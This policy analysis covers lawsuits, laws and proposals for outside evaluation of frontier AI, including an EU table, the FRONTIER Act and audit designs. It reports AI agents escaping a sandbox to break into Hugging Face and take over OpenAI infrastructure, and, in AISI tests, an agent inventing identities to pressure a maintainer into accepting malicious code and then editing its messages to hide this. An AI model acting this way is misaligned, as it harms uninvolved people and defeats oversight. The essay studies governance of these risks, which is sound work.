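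OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered the suit by listing what the company had done since the break-in, including publishing technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Pusateri said OpenAI had "commissioned" an independent report. He was presumably referring to the work by METR and Redwood Research, which did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so OpenAI can't use it to answer California's main complaint.

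The suit could also uncover things the investigators were not allowed to study, because each side in an American lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. The complaint already covers the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, most of which the investigation left out. California had few other ways to learn about such events. Its new law on advanced AI did not even require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out. But a lawsuit is slow, and a settlement could end it before the evidence becomes public.

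### When the evaluator's own test goes wrong

Evaluators can cause incidents as well as investigate them. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to attack real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

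In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm, but acknowledged that several came close.

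Several of AISI's choices contributed. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, both common practice in tests of a model's maximum capabilities. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI had no purpose-built monitoring on the runs, so it found out only when its general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It then stopped every run within an hour.

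AISI openly acknowledged that one of its value judgements had become outdated. It had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. Developers make the same kind of judgement about residual risk, but here the outside evaluator made it and got it wrong. The people at risk were software maintainers who had never agreed to take part.

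Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) compared with 1 of 35 (about 3%). The numbers are small, and the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what others had left online. Still, the difference suggests that AISI should have to explain its test and that Anthropic should have to explain its model's behaviour.

AISI reviewed the incident itself, using automated searches of the transcripts and expert reading, and said it would keep investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also planned to have METR do an independent review, but the two had not agreed on the scope when AISI published its account. METR has the right skills for this, but it works in the same small field as AISI and studies the same companies' models, so it may find it awkward to be harsh.

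The British government, unlike METR, could impose consequences on AISI. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Dunton (2026) notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The department can change AISI's leadership or rules, and members of Parliament can question the minister. If the department and members of Parliament received METR's full review, they could compare AISI's account with an independent one.

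A doctor who makes a serious mistake can face a disciplinary tribunal, which Bovens gives as an example of accountability to a profession. Private AI evaluators have no such tribunal and no licence to lose. Their clients can drop them, but a developer will usually notice a false alarm sooner than a danger its evaluator missed. After the break-ins during its tests, Irregular decided for itself what to fix. It is now helping to write the standards by which others may judge its work.

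## Laws, standards and proposals for governing outside evaluation

No law in force in the EU, California or New York makes every developer of advanced AI hire an outside evaluator before releasing a model. The laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them. California has also begun to regulate the people who check such plans, and the EU can test models itself.

### The European Union's power to evaluate models

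Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that runs it, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". OpenAI's assessors had to negotiate for much less access. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests.

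The Commission chooses the experts, usually after an open call, and a developer can object to a choice but can't veto it. Experts must declare their interests. In judging their independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought the draft of these rules was too weak. Uuk (2026) pointed out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the EU's medicines agency looks back three years at experts' jobs in the industry, and its food safety agency asks about interests over five. Both agencies publish the declarations. The draft also overlooked research funding and access to computing, which some AI evaluators receive from developers. The Commission added declarations of interest to the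 final text but kept the 12-month minimum. The final text's articles on evaluations don't require the Commission to publish the declarations or the results.

The Commission can also keep a model off the EU market before finishing its investigation, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that the developer has probably broken the Act. After an evaluation, it can demand safeguards against a serious risk or have the model withdrawn.

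These powers may not cover some of the models that caused trouble in 2026. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol but not the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

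### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers evaluators that developers hire themselves. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, as well as doing their own tests.

A developer can do without outside evaluators if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also do without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

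Both exceptions depend heavily on the developer's own judgement. An outsider might dispute the developer's view that a new model is as safe as the last one. The exception for failed searches could also apply often, because evaluators are scarce and nobody has settled what makes one qualified. The EU's AI Office was still asking for advice on that in June 2026, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which announced a July workshop on evaluators' independence and qualifications.

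The code also has developers write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can now challenge these criteria, but developers still make the first judgement.

### California and New York

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* notes. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could probably comply by saying so. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The state therefore enforces the developer's judgement about risk and does not make its own.

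New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require an outside evaluation either. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, where California normally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

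Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further California laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the main duties:

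- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not assess its own earlier work, or use staff who were responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months.
- Its report must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its own safety standards.
- It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

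An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general. These rules would make it hard for Accenture's Faculty to do a covered audit of Anthropic while Accenture sells services built on Claude. But the rules apply only to audits of compliance with state law, so Faculty could probably continue its more general safety evaluations.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary, higher tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. They will have to report each year on their methods and on any funding that bears on their independence. Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. But an audit helps a developer in court, because it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the developer's model caused harm. A jury might give an audit a lot of weight even if its scope was narrow.

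OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that it was premature for California to set up a system for approving verifiers when the state did not generally require private companies to have AI audits. The objection has some merit, but a state that required audits first would have no way to tell competent auditors from incompetent ones, a problem that caused trouble in New York City.

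Nine days later, Newsom sped up the timetable with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. SB 813 had allowed until 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

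California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. On 18 November Newsom released expert recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards for advanced models and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature has not enacted any of them.

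### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a promise rather than a law. According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices and to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, noted that the signatories had not explained how they would carry out these promises. Without that detail, a company could claim to have complied after a brief review by a sympathetic consultant.

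The most detailed bill on outside evaluation is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would impose greater duties on larger developers.

A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the results. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models it uses only internally.

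The verifier would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This would end the practice of letting the developer comment on a draft before anyone else sees it. The verifier would also have to describe any material limit on its access. Developers that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The bill has not become law. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, whereas the original bill would have barred states from adding new obligations of this kind. The full revised text had not appeared ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If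 Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and seem eager to act on AI, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the form their effort would take as unclear.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Rule on outside evaluation | Maximum penalty |
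|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Commission can evaluate models or appoint experts | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Independent evaluation, with two exceptions | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclose how outsiders are used | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No requirement to hire an evaluator | $3 million for a repeat violation |
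| California AB 1405 | Signed; unregistered audits banned from 1 January 2029 | Auditors must register and be independent | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Voluntary state approval of verifiers | Loss of approval |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee, under revision | Yearly audits, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

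### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a proper audit of an AI developer could work. Auditors would use secure access to confidential information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security. They would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A single audit need not cover all of these, but the audits together should. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

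The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. It calls the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | Starting point for advanced AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
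| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-4, the most demanding level, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in would have had to establish for themselves that no important step was missing from OpenAI's early records, rather than take the company's word for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilot projects to make that possible.

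Auditors would also list the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion if any of them stopped being true. For example, a conclusion that agents could not escape a test environment might assume they had no internet access, and would lapse as soon as the developer gave them access.

The independence rules go beyond asking auditors to be honest:

- Auditors and developers would have to disclose their financial relationships.
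- Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait.
- Developers and others would urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would enforce government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. But those companies still pay their own auditors, so copying the board would not solve that problem.

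Several of the paper's 40-odd contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could become the auditors it describes. Their experience makes the proposal more practical, but they have an interest in how strict the rules are. Government approval of the standards would be a useful check on that interest. But auditors would still measure a company partly against its own policies. Until lawmakers set a limit on acceptable risk, a careful AAL-2 audit could confirm that a company had followed its policy even if the policy allowed too much risk.

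### AEF-1 and the four-day test of Astra

AEF-1 is more modest and already in use. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes questions for evaluators about how they worked and what conflicts of interest they had. SecureBio's disclosure about its short test of OpenAI's Astra model shows how AEF-1 works and what the auditing proposal would have added.

| | What happened | AEF-1 | *Frontier AI Auditing* at AAL-2 |
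|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Five business days agreed, four received | At least 20 often necessary; disclose the conditions | Periodic deep assessments, and further review after major changes |
| Scope | Biology, with plans cut to fit the time | Disclose the conditions | Company-wide risks, with freedom to adjust the scope as problems emerge |
| Independence | SecureBio completed the disclosure | Answer questions about conflicts of interest | Disclosure, waiting periods and standard terms |
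| Report | Limits published | Publish the answers | Level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning; full version for the board |
| Release | OpenAI decided | OpenAI decides | OpenAI decides, unless a law gives someone else that power |

AEF-1 let readers see how little time SecureBio had to test Astra, when they might otherwise have learned only that the testing took place. But it gave SecureBio no way to get more time, and OpenAI faced no penalty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and that correcting this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

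An AAL-2 audit would have covered much more than the model's answers to biology questions. Auditors could have asked who decided that four days was enough, whether OpenAI's safeguards matched its description of them, and how staff were using Astra before its release. Such an audit could hardly fit into a week, so OpenAI would have had to start it much earlier or delay the model.

The *FRONTIER Act* would have created firmer duties. It would have required timely access to the records, staff and systems that the verifier reasonably needed. A verifier that ran out of time would have had to tell the government and, eventually, the public. OpenAI could still have released Astra unless the government found that a catastrophe was imminent.

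### Five ways to organise outside evaluation

Better standards can improve an evaluation without changing who holds the power. The five designs below differ mainly in how they divide that power.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | An independent fund | Developers, through the fund | Developer | Developer |
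| Licensed private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a licensed group | Developer | Congress in general terms, the verifier in each case | Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Lawmakers set the required cover; the insurer sets the price | Insurer, if the law bans uninsured releases |
| Public evaluators, as in the American AI Security Act | Government | Taxpayers | Government agency | Government, within a time limit |
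| Public incident body | The body itself, or the law that creates it | Not yet specified | The body, for containment | Not yet specified |

### Pooled funding with independent assignment

Tech Policy Press published a detailed version of this design in July 2025. Each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which came to between $10 million and $50 million for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

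This design is the closest to the Gujarat reform, in which a central fund paid auditors whom the factories could not choose. It would also raise substantial money, since a single company's payment at the top of the range would be more than three times the contributions METR received in 2024.

The main objection is that the industry could still control the fund. Under the proposal, the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would convene the founders and provide the initial funding. Companies that disliked the fund's assessors could cut their contributions. A government could deal with this by making the payments compulsory and appointing the fund's managers. Even a perfectly independent fund would only improve the evidence about risk and make that evidence harder to ignore, and the developer would still decide how much risk to accept.

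### Licensed private verifiers

In this design, the state decides what outcome it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve it. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, one of the experts behind California's November recommendations, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The nonprofit Fathom has promoted it to lawmakers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, and Virginia is studying the idea. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than lawmakers and can adapt their methods as it develops.

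The *FRONTIER Act* is unusual because it defines acceptable risk. A developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the probability of catastrophe, p, satisfied

p × $1,000 billion < $20 billion, or p < 2%.

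A verifier who valued the benefits at $5 billion would set the limit at 0.5%. If both verifiers put the probability at 1%, they would reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. The bill therefore moves a large value judgement from the developer to the verifier, but lets the developer choose the verifier. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people at risk get little of the benefit.

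The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers who depend on developers for business have a financial incentive to be lenient. New York's inspection garages passed more cars when they had rivals nearby, and verifiers competing for a handful of developers could face even more pressure to be lenient.

Fathom (2026) answers that, under the bill, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would make verifiers accountable in a way that most AI evaluators now are not. It would work best for failures that show up quickly, such as a monitoring system that doesn't work, and would do much less to deter a verifier from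 underestimating the risk of a catastrophe that might not happen for decades. It could also encourage verifiers to recommend every remedy they can think of, so that they have a defence later.

Fathom also says the bill gives the government too few ways to make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent. At that point, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the July 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. A verifier would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Secretary.

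### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the danger, so they would have a reason to hire strict evaluators and charge careless developers more. They could ask for the same tests repeatedly and compare companies, as they do in other industries. If the law also banned uninsured releases, an insurer could in effect block a model's release by refusing to cover it.

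This design gives the evaluator's client a financial reason to want bad news, which none of the others does. But insurance works poorly for the largest harms. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected payout is only

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year.

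The premium would then reflect about 1% of the danger. Tech Policy Press similarly warned that AI risks are harder to insure than local ones, such as car accidents, because they are global and systemic. Insurers also have little past data for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and a policy can't compensate people for the loss of something that has no price.

One reply is to raise the limit by having developers share large losses, as American nuclear power companies do through a compulsory pool. Each developer would have a reason to care how safely the others operate. This could bring premiums closer to the real risk, though the government would still have to cover losses beyond the pool. Insurance therefore seems better suited to break-ins and fraud than to disasters that could bankrupt the insurers.

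### Public evaluators

A government can do the testing itself, though in the United States developers' participation is still voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, agencies must set up a system through which developers can let the government examine an advanced model for as long as 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. Nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

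The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. The bill is in committee. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

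Critics of this design worry about the government's competence and impartiality. Britain's AI Security Institute let agents attack real people during its tests, and a government might favour a national champion or punish a company that had criticised it. But a minister, unlike a private evaluator, answers to parliament for such failures, and a court can review an abuse of power. Both checks would work better if the government published clear criteria.

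The bill's scope and deadline are bigger weaknesses. The NSA would test only whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so it could pass a model that was likely to escape its developer's control. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model before testing was finished. This protects companies from endless delay, but it puts the burden of proof on an agency that may not have enough staff to test every model in time.

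### A public body for incidents

In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a public register of serious safety incidents. According to Infostart, they argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, and that developers should at first isolate the most advanced models from outside networks and put them under independent supervision.

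Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thought the recent incidents mostly showed engineering mistakes rather than a threat to human existence. He may be right about the cause, but that is hardly an argument against the body, because containment standards are supposed to prevent engineering mistakes and a public register would help developers learn from each other's. People can agree that a test should not lead to a break-in at another company even if they disagree about whether AI could end humanity.

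Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that the EU's AI Act can deal with the risks from uncontrolled AI systems. That would make a new body less necessary in Europe, but only if the Act covers research models as well as released ones.

American proposals leave gaps that the scientists' body could fill. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order them to slow or shut down a system. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out, the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would define incidents more broadly, to include any loss of control over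 an advanced model, and set a 72-hour reporting deadline. But the reports would be confidential, and Congress would receive only anonymised totals.

Developers might describe incidents less frankly if the reports were public. The body could reduce this problem by delaying publication of technical details that would help attackers, and lawmakers could set penalties for failing to report. The body would also need legal power to demand records and choose the dates it examines. Without that power, it could register that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, but it would need OpenAI's permission to find out what they did there.
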